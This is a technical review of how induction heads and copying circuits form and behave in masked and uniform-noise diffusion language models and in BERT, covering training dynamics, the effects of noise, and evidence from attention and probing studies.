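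This is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that one matching neighbour is enough to find the source, that tokens further away don't help, and that all of BERT's chosen tokens become masks. Real passages also recur with changes or more than twice. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives a figure for ordinary text. Its training method excludes from the loss every token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens seen earlier in the same text, and these made up 31.7% of tokens (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion). Many such pairs are probably common phrases that a model could predict without copying. A count for masked models would have to add matches on the right and matches later in the text, then subtract those that masking hides.

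Even so, the calculation makes it less likely that the diffusion models' earlier rise came from having more examples where copying helps. Under the cosine schedule, copying can help with about the same share of the loss as in a causal model, and the number of such examples is about seven times smaller. How useful each example is for learning may matter more. In about a third of cases, both pathways are usable at once, and together they can raise attention to the source much more than either does alone. This could help a weak circuit develop, but nobody has tested it in these models.

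### Sudden learning in other masked models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had already observed abrupt learning under masked training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they followed BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, through pretraining. Its loss fell sharply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. As the fall began, some heads started to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb's object, and the model's accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones jumped soon afterwards. When they added a penalty for this kind of attention, the jump in accuracy did not happen. At their batch size, the fall in loss came after 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, within the range where Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in causal models. But the study did not measure induction heads, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

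Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer BERT to fill in missing numbers in 7-by-7 matrices, with 30% of the entries hidden. The matrices had rank 2, so every row was a combination of the same two rows, and a model could often work out a missing entry from the visible ones. The loss plateaued for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly at around step 15,000.

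Before the drop, the model reproduced the visible entries and predicted roughly 0 for the hidden ones. When the researchers replaced the masks with a token for another number, such as 0.44, the model returned that number, which confirmed that it was copying its input. Attention played almost no part at this stage. Forcing every head to attend equally to all positions left the error on hidden entries unchanged at 0.224. After the drop, the same intervention raised that error from 0.013 to 0.218, almost to its level before the drop. Many heads now attended to entries in the same row or column as the one being predicted.

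"Copying" means something different here than in the rest of this subject. The early model repeats each number in place, which requires no search for a matching context, and the later model has to calculate its answers. So the experiment is evidence that masked training can produce sudden changes in attention, but not evidence of induction heads.

The researchers also retrained one component at a time from scratch, with the others fixed in their final state. The MLPs and token embeddings learned steadily. For the attention layers and the position embeddings, which tell the model where each entry stands, the loss again plateaued and then dropped suddenly. This suggests that the hard part is learning where to attend. In a follow-up, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found the same bottleneck in small transformers trained on a range of algorithmic tasks. Attention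 patterns were already improving during the plateau, and intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account that applies directly to the first half of the copying circuit. It analyses a single attention layer that learns to output the token before each position, without a causal mask, so the layer can attend in both directions. The analysis describes the attention pattern by how much attention is spread evenly over the text and how much falls on the previous token. As the amount of training data grows, the best solution jumps from the even pattern to the previous-token one, at about 300 training sequences in the paper's example. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the previous-token pattern emerges gradually.

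Sudden learning therefore doesn't depend on reading from left to right. Because the task wraps around at the ends of the sequence, left and right are interchangeable, and the same analysis should hold for a next-token head. But every token in the task is visible, and the theory doesn't cover the later heads that match and copy.

Masked training can also give different results with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model eight times to find paths through small graphs, changing only the seed, and some runs solved the task while others stalled. Catruna and Radoi's results were more uniform. All six models they analyzed contained the circuit, but three runs at each depth are too few to rule out occasional failures. Causal models can vary too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that copying emerges sharply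 in the runs that learn it, along with a previous-token head and a copying head.

### What predicts the timing

Researchers can now predict fairly well when induction heads will appear in a causal model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with different settings and recorded when attention to the correct source began to rise. The number of training steps before this point followed

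$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. The predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.986, including for existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the sequence length brings the heads about 35% earlier when measured in steps, but about 30% later when measured in tokens, because each step then uses twice as many.

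For the batch size and sequence length that Catruna and Radoi used, the formula predicts about 2,000 steps, but they saw the jump at 8,000 steps or later. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the formula predicts when attention starts to shift, not when copying becomes strong. Catruna and Radoi's models also had no MLPs, and their learning rate was rising for the first 10,000 steps. The formula predicts the same number of steps for both models in a matched pair, so it can't explain why the diffusion models' scores rose first.

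Whether the heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated training data in which they controlled how often a token A returned after an earlier A B (frequency) and how often B followed it again (reliability). Induction heads needed a combination of the two, but reliability mattered more than frequency. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens were returns, B had to follow about 37% of the time, and if only 1% were, about 89%.

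Copying from the same text might be more reliable for a masked model than for a causal model, because a source that matches the context on both sides of the masked token is more likely to contain the right answer. It is unknown how much of this benefit masking cancels.

The evidence is less consistent on whether repetition makes the heads appear earlier. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition in ordinary text made the heads' attention rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that certain training examples did affect timing. They estimated which examples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia, a family of open causal models, and retrained versions with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or suppressed the heads,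 and repeating them made the heads appear earlier. Changing the same number of random examples had little effect. The influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

Most versions eventually reached similar scores. The heads kept developing even when the researchers randomly discarded the learning signal from 95% of the examples. Much of the training data seems to contribute a little to the circuit, and the repetitive examples seem mainly to affect how fast it forms. The abrupt rise can therefore follow a long period in which training steadily pushes the model in one direction.

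Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain how steady training can produce a sudden improvement. Attention starts out spread evenly, so in a sequence of $T$ tokens the relevant one gets only about $1/T$ of it, and the model learns little from that token. Once the output weights begin to use the token, attention to it becomes more useful and grows, which speeds up the learning of the output weights. In their simplest model, the length of the plateau before the improvement is roughly proportional to $T$, or to $T/B$ if the relevant token appears $B$ times.

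Two-layer transformers behaved similarly on a task that requires recalling which value came with a given key. Repeating the key within the text shortened the wait by up to a factor of four. The wait grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, and the researchers suggest this is because two attention layers have to learn together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for a minimal model, where the wait grows with the square of the context length. The two layers also seem to develop at the same time in practice. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which uses a stripped-down copying task, previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second were both undetectable at step 120 and present by step 200. Singh and colleagues fixed parts of a causal model's activity throughout training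 and traced the timing of the jump to three interacting subcircuits.

These results seem to contradict the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, in which induction heads form earlier when sequences are longer. They argue that a longer stretch of ordinary text helps the heads form by providing more tokens per step and more repeated phrases, but also makes the right source to copy from harder to find. Recall tasks mainly expose this last effect.

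These effects might have different weights in masked models. A blank's source competes with every other position in the text, rather than only earlier ones as in a causal model, but each blank also has potential sources on both sides. Aoyama and colleagues tested their formula only on causal models, and the Pythia retraining experiments used only causal models too. Catruna and Radoi kept batch size, sequence length and masking schedule fixed, so their curves can't show whether the formula holds for masked models. Varying only the masking schedule would be a useful test. If the timing depends on how common copyable answers are, models trained at a constant 15% mask rate should learn to copy sooner than models trained with a mask rate drawn uniformly at random, because 15% masking gives both a larger share of copyable answers and more of them per text.

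## What masking and random noise do to copying

Masking also limits copying in a trained model, because it can hide the answer in the other copy or the neighbouring tokens that lead to it. But masked positions are easy to identify, whereas random noise replaces tokens with false ones that nothing marks as wrong.

### Copying in heavily masked text

Catruna and Radoi masked increasing shares of their repeated random sequences while keeping the two nearest tokens on each side of a blank visible. The two-layer models' induction score, again the gain in log probability from having a second copy, rose slightly, from 4.31 nats to 4.71 at a mask rate of 90%. When they masked the nearby tokens instead, the score fell to about 0.5 nats. The second copy makes the correct token about 110 times as probable at 4.71 nats, but only about 1.6 times as probable at 0.5 nats. The three-layer models showed the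 same pattern.

So the overall amount of masking matters little if the right few tokens are visible. The slight rise may come from reduced competition for attention. A head that puts a quarter of its attention on the source when 511 other positions compete equally would put over three quarters there if only 50 did. The actual rise is much smaller, so masked positions probably still receive some attention.

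The remaining 0.5 nats is more than the 0.03 nats the models scored when nothing around the blank matched the source. Here the more distant tokens still match, so they probably help a little once the closer ones are hidden.

Random masking rarely leaves such a favourable arrangement. Suppose the other copy is intact, but each token around the blank is masked with probability 90%. Both immediate neighbours are then visible for only 1% of blanks, and all four of the nearest tokens for 0.01%. If masking affects both copies equally, the earlier formula $2u^3-u^5$, where $u$ is the share of visible tokens, gives 0.2%. The circuit can work at a mask rate of 90%, but the tokens it needs are seldom visible until more of the text is unmasked.

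### Copying across several unmasking steps

During generation, more of the text becomes visible at every step. Suppose the prompt contains "Quill paid Marlow twice before leaving Ghent", and the model is completing a second copy that so far reads "Quill ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ Ghent". In the first step, the circuit can fill in "paid" by matching "Quill" on its left, and "leaving" by matching "Ghent" on its right. In the second step, it can match these two new words to fill in "Marlow" and "before". The third step fills in "twice", which by then has a visible neighbour on each side.

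Filling five blanks takes three steps, while a causal model would need five. A sampler that keeps the most confident predictions, as LLaDA's can, would tend to fill the blanks in this order without any special rule, because those next to visible tokens are the easiest to fill by copying.

The model can also copy from newly revealed tokens. Suppose "Marlow" is missing from both copies, and the model gives "Marlow" a 60% probability and "Oberon" 40% in each blank. If the sampler fills one blank first, the model can copy that name into the other, even if the other comes earlier in the text. If the sampler fills both in the same step, it draws the two names independently, and they agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Generating text in fewer steps therefore gives the model fewer chances to keep repeated passages consistent by copying.

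A wrong choice spreads in the same way. If the sampler reveals "Oberon" first, the circuit can copy the error into the other passage. Both errors would remain in the finished text, because in standard masked diffusion a token never changes after the model has filled it in (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, 2025).

This account is a deduction from the circuit. Catruna and Radoi measured single predictions and did not follow the heads through a whole generation.

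### The implicit timestep

The small models also encode how much of the whole text is masked. Many diffusion models receive this noise level as an extra input, called the timestep, but Catruna and Radoi's models do not. The researchers therefore looked for the mask rate in the residual stream with a linear probe, a regression that predicts a quantity from the vector at a single position. The probe could not predict the mask rate at all from the input embeddings. After the first attention layer, it explained 82% to 91% of the variation ($R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91) in all six models, at both masked and visible positions.

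One attention layer is enough to compute this. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a text in which a fraction $r$ of the tokens are masks, it adds

$$r\,W_O W_V\, m + (1-r)\,W_O W_V\, \bar e$$

to every position, where $m$ is the embedding of the mask token and $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the visible tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the mask rate. This is the simplest possible mechanism, and the models may use a different one.

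A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so Catruna and Radoi also tested whether the mask rate affects predictions. They kept the visible tokens around a blank fixed and masked more tokens further away. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This result alone is ambiguous, because masking distant tokens also removes information that might have helped.

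Catruna and Radoi then changed only the part of the vector that represents the mask rate, replacing its value in a lightly masked run with the value from the same position in a heavily masked run. This reproduced 13% to 88% of the rise in entropy, about 40% on average, while a change of the same size in a random direction had little effect. The models therefore use the mask rate, though to very different degrees. The researchers expected only a partial effect, because later layers can recompute the true rate from the other positions.

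It isn't obvious why a masked model would need the mask rate. Masking picks tokens without regard to what they are, so the ideal prediction for a blank depends only on which tokens are visible and where. But a small model can't make full use of the visible tokens, and the mask rate may be a simple guide to how confident it should be.

The inserted mask rate's effect on entropy is only loosely connected to copying. Copying stayed strong at high mask rates when the nearby tokens were visible, so the circuit does not seem to depend on the implicit timestep. A change in confidence could still affect which blanks a sampler fills first. Catruna and Radoi measured only how the inserted mask rate affects entropy, not whether it changes the induction score.

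### Random tokens in place of masks

In uniform-noise diffusion, the noise level matters for every prediction, because it determines how likely a visible token is to be true. Utpala, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, give the ideal calculation. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and each token in the text survives the noise with probability $a$. A position now shows the token $s$. If $\pi(s)$ is the probability of $s$ judged from all the other positions, then

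$$\frac{P(s \text{ is original})}{P(s \text{ is a replacement})} = \frac{V a}{1-a}\,\pi(s).$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and half the tokens replaced at random, the token shown is probably original if the rest of the text gives it more than a 1-in-50,000 chance. That is the average chance across the vocabulary, but most tokens fall far below it because a few plausible ones take up most of the probability. If the token is a replacement, the best prediction of the original is $\pi$, the distribution given by the rest of the text. Copying affects $\pi$ because a matching passage elsewhere raises the probability of the token it contains.

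In ordinary text, false tokens are usually easy to detect. Utpala and colleagues trained uniform-noise models with 170 million parameters and used the formula to estimate whether each token was original. Given one original and one replaced token, the estimate ranked them correctly at least 96% of the time. Recovering the original token was harder. The researchers let the model apply two of its early layers up to 12 times, and 93% to 94% of the resulting improvement came from better predictions at replaced tokens. At high noise levels, the improvement was largest where some neighbours were false and smaller where nearly all were. This suggests that extra computation helps most when a prediction has to draw on a mixture of true and false neighbours, though the experiments did not measure copying.

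Uniform noise creates a problem for the copying circuit that masking does not, because it replaces some neighbours with false ones. A false neighbour leaves the tag of a real word, which may match the wrong passage, whereas a masked neighbour leaves the same mask vector everywhere and so cannot point to any particular passage. The tokens the circuit needs are present equally often in both cases, with probability $2a^3-a^5$ when both copies are noisy, but under uniform noise the input does not show when they are present.

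A head could match the position's own token, such as "Marlow", with the same token in the other copy, as well as matching their neighbours. Two random replacements would almost never coincide, so agreement between the copies is strong evidence that both are right. When the tokens differ, the model could keep the visible one or copy the one at the source, so the visible token can interfere with copying.

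### When two noisy copies disagree

A small case shows how close this competition can be. Suppose a text contains two copies of a passage, and each token is independently kept with probability $a$. We ignore chance matches and anything the model knows about language, and assume it has correctly aligned the copies. For a given pair of matching positions, both tokens are original with probability $a^2$, and then they agree. Each is the only original one with probability $a(1-a)$, and both are replacements with probability $(1-a)^2$. If the tokens disagree, the probability that the one at the current position is right is

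$$\frac{a(1-a)}{2a(1-a)+(1-a)^2}=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The token in the other copy has exactly the same probability of being right.

| Share of tokens kept | Current token right | Other copy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |

The general formula gives the same answer. Based on the other copy alone, the token shown has only a $(1-a)/V$ chance of being the original, so the odds in its favour simplify to $a$, which is a probability of $a/(1+a)$.

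In masked diffusion, when one copy has a blank where the other has a visible token, copying the visible token is always right if the text really repeats. With uniform noise, copying from a single equally noisy source is never better than keeping the current token. If the two tokens differ, the model needs other evidence to choose between them, such as the rest of the sentence or a third copy. If two other copies agree, they are almost certainly right, so a head that spreads its attention over several matching sources could be more useful here than one that attends to only one.

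A difference in reliability also breaks the tie. If the model knows that the source has a higher probability $b$ of being original, then after a disagreement the source is right with probability

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{1-ab}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=0.9$, copying is right with probability 82%, compared with 9% for keeping the current token. If the source is certain to be clean ($b=1$), copying is always right, as in masked diffusion.

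The training loss may affect whether the network has to handle this competition. The models of Utpala and colleagues use a loss whose ideal output is $\pi$, the prediction from the other positions alone. The sampling formula then accounts for the visible token outside the network. When predicting the token at a position, such a network should treat that position almost as if it held a mask, so a circuit like the one in masked models might suit it. A network trained to predict the clean token directly must learn when to keep the visible token and when to copy one from elsewhere in the context.

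### Mixing masks with random tokens

Some models combine masking with uniform noise. This makes copying easier than under uniform noise alone, because masks mark which tokens are missing and most visible tokens are correct. BERT's training is a mild case. By the proportions given earlier, 88% of its input tokens are visible and 86.5% are both visible and correct, so a visible source token is correct about 98% of the time.

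The main reason for adding random tokens is to let a diffusion model revise its text. Von Rütte and colleagues trained models on mixed noise, including one with 20% uniform noise, then let them repeatedly replace tokens in finished samples. Sample quality, measured by the perplexity another language model assigned, improved by up to 55%. In one sample, the model corrected "Mexico City is the largest city in France" by changing the country to Mexico. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model about the size of GPT-2 replaces wrong tokens directly, without masking them again first, so a correction can take one step instead of two.

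In principle, this lets a model change a copied error that would otherwise be permanent. But a random token seldom fits its context, whereas a wrong name copied from a similar passage may fit well and even have a second copy that seems to confirm it. Under the formula above, a high $\pi(s)$ favors keeping the token. So a model could learn to correct random noise and still miss its own copying errors. Neither study tests corrections in repeated passages.

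### Uniform noise in large models

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) compares masked, uniform-noise and mixed models at many sizes. All three kinds reached similar losses for a given amount of computation, and the uniform-noise models did not fall behind the masked ones as they grew, even though their task is harder. Uniform-noise models needed more parameters and less data than masked ones to make the best use of that computation. The largest uniform-noise model had 10 billion parameters and followed the predicted trend.

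Getting good answers from large uniform-noise models has taken more work. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes converting a 7-billion-parameter causal model to uniform noise. Without a hint at each position about how likely the token there was to be a replacement, the model soon collapsed into repeating a single token. The paper attributes this to the model confusing the tokens it should rely on with those it should change, which masks would have kept apart.

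LUDI-7B, which uses the hints and a modified loss, averaged 65.3 across eight benchmarks, compared with 64.7 for a masked model trained on the same data with the same budget. The hints also let the model compare the reliability of two disagreeing copies, which was not possible in the small case. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully activated the model's ability to correct itself, since its own errors are unlike the random noise it saw in training.

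Most large diffusion language models still use masking, including LLaDA and its successors of up to 100 billion parameters. The main exception is DiffusionGemma, an openly available model that Google DeepMind made from its causal model Gemma 4. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion for each token. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, the reason for using uniform noise is that masked models cannot revise a token once they have filled it in.

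According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens. At every step, the model predicts the whole block, and the sampler accepts the most certain predictions and replaces all other tokens with new random ones. A block takes about 12 steps on average and at most 48. The model can change an accepted token only until the block is finished.

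The noise affects only the current block. The prompt and finished blocks are clean, so a source there is a fully reliable record of what the text contains, although a finished block may include errors. This corresponds to $b=1$ in the small case. Keeping and copying tie only when both copies are in the block the model is still writing.

However, DiffusionGemma reads the prompt and finished blocks with causal attention, so no position there can receive information from the token after it. When copying from this text, a head can still match left neighbours, but the half of the two-sided circuit that matches right neighbours cannot work as Catruna and Radoi describe it.

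Text to the right of the position being filled could contribute in a different way. Suppose the prompt contains X A Y, and the model is filling the position before another Y. If a previous-token head has written the identity of A at the Y in the prompt, another head could attend to that Y and copy A from it by V-composition. That head would then attend one position to the right of A. LUDI-7B also processes earlier text causally, so the same reasoning applies to it.

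Both models began as causal models, which probably already had induction heads. DiffusionGemma can still generate text from left to right, and its benchmark scores when it does so are between those of its diffusion mode and the original Gemma 4. The conversion therefore seems to have preserved much of the causal machinery, but we can't infer from this which heads the diffusion mode uses.

At each position, DiffusionGemma also averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds the result into the next step. This preserves some information about the last prediction even when the sampler has just put a random token there. An average spread across many tokens could also indicate that a token is unreliable, which may be why DiffusionGemma works without LUDI-7B's hints, though nobody has tested this explanation.

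*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) found that each of these averages could be reduced to its eight most probable tokens without lowering benchmark performance. Some of these tokens ended up at nearby positions in the finished text, so the model had apparently predicted them before settling their exact positions. A copied passage whose alignment is still uncertain would produce this pattern, but ordinary writing could too. The paper studies the information passed between steps and does not identify copying heads.

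No known study looks for induction heads in a uniform-noise or mixed-noise model. Catruna and Radoi caution that uniform-noise models may not learn the same circuit or the same implicit timestep, since there are no masks to count. The usual test would also need changes because it uses random tokens, which such a model treats as noise. Corrupting one of two copies also leaves even an ideal model with the tie described above. Placing an intact copy in a clean prompt would avoid the tie. For DiffusionGemma, researchers could then check whether attention falls on the source or one position to its right.

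### Continuous diffusion

Continuous diffusion models pass vectors between steps instead of definite tokens. Early versions added random noise to word embeddings, gradually removed it, and rounded the results to the nearest words. The DiffusionGemma technical report argues that this process often drifts towards vectors that correspond to no word and round to incoherent text.

A more recent model, LAW, passes only the average embedding of its predictions between steps, rather than an arbitrary vector, and chooses tokens once, at the end. *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva et al., 2026) reports that LAW solved 96.5% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 58.4% for a standard uniform-noise model and 30.2% for a masked one. A uniform-noise model that passes its internal state between steps solved 91.0%, so much of the gain may come from remembering earlier predictions. Sudoku requires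 a model to satisfy many constraints at once, so these scores are weak evidence about copying from a repeated passage.

The equations of the copying circuit suggest how it might behave with averaged embeddings. If a position's left neighbour is X with probability $p$, and other words share the remaining probability, the position's tag is a mixture containing X's tag at strength $p$. Ignoring LayerNorm and accidental overlaps between words, its match with a source preceded by X is $p$ times as strong as a full match. Attention to the source falls much faster than the match strength does. With 511 equal competitors, a full match worth 6 units puts 44% of a head's attention on the source, while a half-strength match puts about 4% there.

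Averaging therefore weakens copying while the neighbours are uncertain. In this example, choosing definite tokens would give a full match about half the time and a false neighbour the other half. A continuous model would instead copy little at first, then much more as its predictions of the neighbours became more certain. No head-by-head study of copying in continuous diffusion models has been found either, so it is unknown whether they learn such a circuit.

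## Signs of induction heads in BERT

BERT has heads that resemble both stages of the two-sided circuit. Some attend to the tokens on either side, and others attend from a masked token to the matching position in another copy of the passage. Researchers found these heads by recording attention, and separate work shows that BERT often takes its answers from the input text. But no known study has tested whether BERT copies less when these heads are removed.

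### Neighbour heads

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads) on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put on average more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, did the same for the next token.

Most of these heads come early enough to supply neighbour tags to later layers. Catruna and Radoi found that removing heads of this kind from small diffusion models greatly weakened copying. In BERT they may have other uses, since neighbours matter for grammar too. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used to study syntax, a particle, such as "up" in "give up", belonged to the word just before it 91% of the time.

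The Wikipedia passages also contained no masks. A head that responds to the current word as well as to position might behave differently at a mask.

Many of BERT's heads seem to have little effect much of the time. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues calculated how sensitive BERT's loss was to each attention weight and found that, from layer 5 on, changing the amount of attention to the separator would barely affect the loss. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. For example, a head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attends to the separator when the current word isn't a noun. A copying head could also attend to the separator when the text has no repetition, which would make the head easy to miss in ordinary passages.

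### Attention in repeated random text

Cynthia Chen's *Exploring Induction Heads*, an undated web article about a project at Harvard University, describes a search for the heads that might do the copying. Chen gave BERT 200 random tokens followed by the same 200 tokens, masked one token in the second copy, and measured where each head attended from the masked position. The project's induction score is an amount of attention, averaged over 50 trials.

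Several heads, all in the last three layers, attended strongly to the source position. Chen also measured attention to the tokens on either side of the source. Only head 9 in layer 9 stood out for the token before it, and only head 2 in layer 8 for the token after it.

The heads that attend to the source fit the circuit in the small diffusion models. The other two would fit the V-composition route. If a next-token head has already written the answer into the position before the source, head 9 in layer 9 could read it there. It might equally be reading information about the neighbour itself. We can't tell which from the head's attention, because attention doesn't show what the head writes.

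In the standard test the source is always exactly 200 tokens back, so a head could score well by attending that far back regardless of the tokens. A second version of the test makes this explanation less likely. Chen shuffled the tokens in the second copy so that the blank's left and right neighbours appeared in different places in the first copy, at varying distances from the blank. The heads that had attended to the source now attended faintly to both places. Heads that match on both sides should do this, because each place now matches on only one side.

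Chen also repeated the random tokens three times, so that the blank had a source on each side. (Three copies of 200 tokens would exceed BERT's limit of 512, so these passages must have been shorter.) The same heads divided their attention between the earlier and later sources, as heads that can copy from either direction should.

In BERT Small, Medium and Large, which have 4, 8 and 24 layers, the high-scoring heads were again in the later layers. Chen suggests this is because heads that directly affect the prediction have less distance to pass information when they are near the output. She also tested BERT Tiny, which has two layers of two heads each. That is just enough for one previous-token head, one next-token head and a layer to do the copying, so Tiny would be a convenient model to analyze.

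Chen reports where the heads attend but not whether BERT fills the blank correctly, which is the largest gap in this evidence. Attention also reflects only the QK half of a head. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of Pythia's training data, Chen and colleagues replaced their measure of a whole induction head with one based on attention alone, and the new measure was worse at identifying the training examples that helped the heads develop.

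Tests on random text can also miss relevant heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 Small, describes a head that attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name in ordinary text but does not stand out on repeated random tokens. BERT could have similar heads that Chen's maps miss.

### The effect of a longer context

Chen also tested whether BERT predicts better when it has more text. She took the first 50 and the first 500 tokens of Wikipedia articles, masked one random token in each excerpt, and compared BERT's losses. Over 50 trials, the loss was 0.23 lower on average with the longer excerpt. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a drop of that size makes the correct token about 26% more probable.

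This suggests in-context learning in the broad sense, but it doesn't separate copying from other effects of a longer excerpt. A longer excerpt also gives BERT more information about the article's subject and style. Short excerpts also more often lack useful words to the right of the blank, because one token in ten is within five tokens of the end in a 50-token excerpt, compared with one in a hundred in a 500-token excerpt.

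The comparison is also noisy, because Chen masked a different token in each excerpt and some tokens are much harder to predict than others. If the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average difference over 50 independent pairs would have a standard error of 0.4 nats, larger than the effect she measured. A better test would mask the same token in both excerpts and check whether the extra text helps more when it contains another copy of that token.

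### Answers taken from the prompt

There is stronger evidence that BERT uses words from its input as answers, even when they are wrong. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a misleading word in front of fill-in-the-blank factual questions that BERT-large, the 24-layer version, had answered correctly. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". For Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, it gave Moscow a probability of about 30% and Kiev 20%. With "Kiev?" in front of the question, Kiev received almost all of the probability and Moscow about 0.2%.

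The effect depended on the planted word. The table shows how far precision (the share of questions where the right answer ranked first) fell from 100% in the largest group of 7,034 questions.

| Planted word | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | Fall in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22 |
| Correct answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48 |
| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | Prussia? | 60 |
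| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41 |

BERT is copying from the prompt here, but mostly not by induction. The words around "Kiev?" don't match those around the blank, so a head that matches on neighbouring words can't find it. Having the answer in the input without a matching context barely helped the small diffusion models. BERT must have some other way of making words from the prompt more likely, perhaps one that depends on whether the word is a suitable kind of answer.

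Placing "Pigeon?" before "A beagle is a type of ___" raised BERT's probability for "pigeon" relative to "dog" about fiftyfold, though "dog" remained slightly more probable. An increase of this size would often be enough to make a word the top prediction if BERT already gave it a fairly high probability, but not if the word was chosen at random.

In one of Kassner and Schütze's handwritten examples, "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", BERT filled in "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem". An induction head could have contributed, because "of" comes before both "Antioch" and the blank. But Antioch is also a city, like Jerusalem, which could explain the error just as well.

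BERT can also use longer passages to answer correctly. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave BERT-large Wikipedia text relevant to each question, without training it further. Its average precision rose from 30.5% to 63.6%. On dates of birth it rose from 1.4% to 98.1%, so nearly all of those answers must have come from the passage.

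BERT copies selectively, though. Petroni and colleagues gave it passages about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. Precision fell by 12.4 points when they ran the passage and question together, but by only 0.5 points when they put a separator between them. BERT's training included a second task, judging whether two passages were consecutive, and the researchers suspect that this judgement limits how much BERT draws on an unrelated passage. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained without that task, was easier to mislead. If they are right, a complete account of copying in BERT would need to include a mechanism that controls when it happens, as well as heads that match and copy.

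A passage also helps BERT somewhat when the answer is masked. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that retrieved passages raised BERT-large's precision from 34.8% to 64.1% when they contained the answer, and lowered it slightly when they didn't. Across all questions, passages raised precision from 30.4% to 41.4%. Precision was still 35.7% when the answer was masked throughout the passage, so nearly half of the gain did not require a visible answer to copy. Most of the remaining gain came from passages in which BERT could work out the masked answer from the other words. Accuracy on questions with a supporting passage therefore overstates how much BERT copies.

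The ability to use unfamiliar tokens can also disappear during training. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, trained small BERT-style models to fill blanks by copying a noun and an adjective from a short sequence, in an order that depended on a query word. Early in training, the models could do this even for unseen tokens with random embeddings. They later lost this ability but still handled familiar tokens almost perfectly. Periodically resetting the embeddings during training preserved the ability. Because the task also requires telling nouns from adjectives, the models may have lost that skill rather than the ability to copy. Anand and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in full-size BERT models when they tested whether the models' internal vectors distinguished unfamiliar nouns from adjectives.

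### Interventions on BERT-like models

The closest causal evidence comes from search models. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied a compact 12-layer relative of BERT that scores documents for relevance to a query. They ran it on pairs of documents that differed by one extra occurrence of a query word, then transferred the output of individual heads from one run to the other while holding the rest fixed. This technique, called path patching, shows which heads pass on information about the extra word. They found "matching heads" in the early layers, in which each token attends most strongly to other occurrences of itself and weakly to similar words. These heads affect the relevance score through heads in later layers. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) similarly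 traces the effect of repeated query words to a few heads in another search model.

So encoders of this type can have heads that detect repetition and affect the output. But these heads compare a visible token with other copies of itself, which is impossible at a masked position, where the token is hidden. The models were also adapted for ranking documents rather than predicting words. Clark and colleagues found a comparable head in layer 5 of ordinary BERT. Given a mention of a person or thing, it attended most to an earlier mention of it 65% of the time, but this head too had the current word available.

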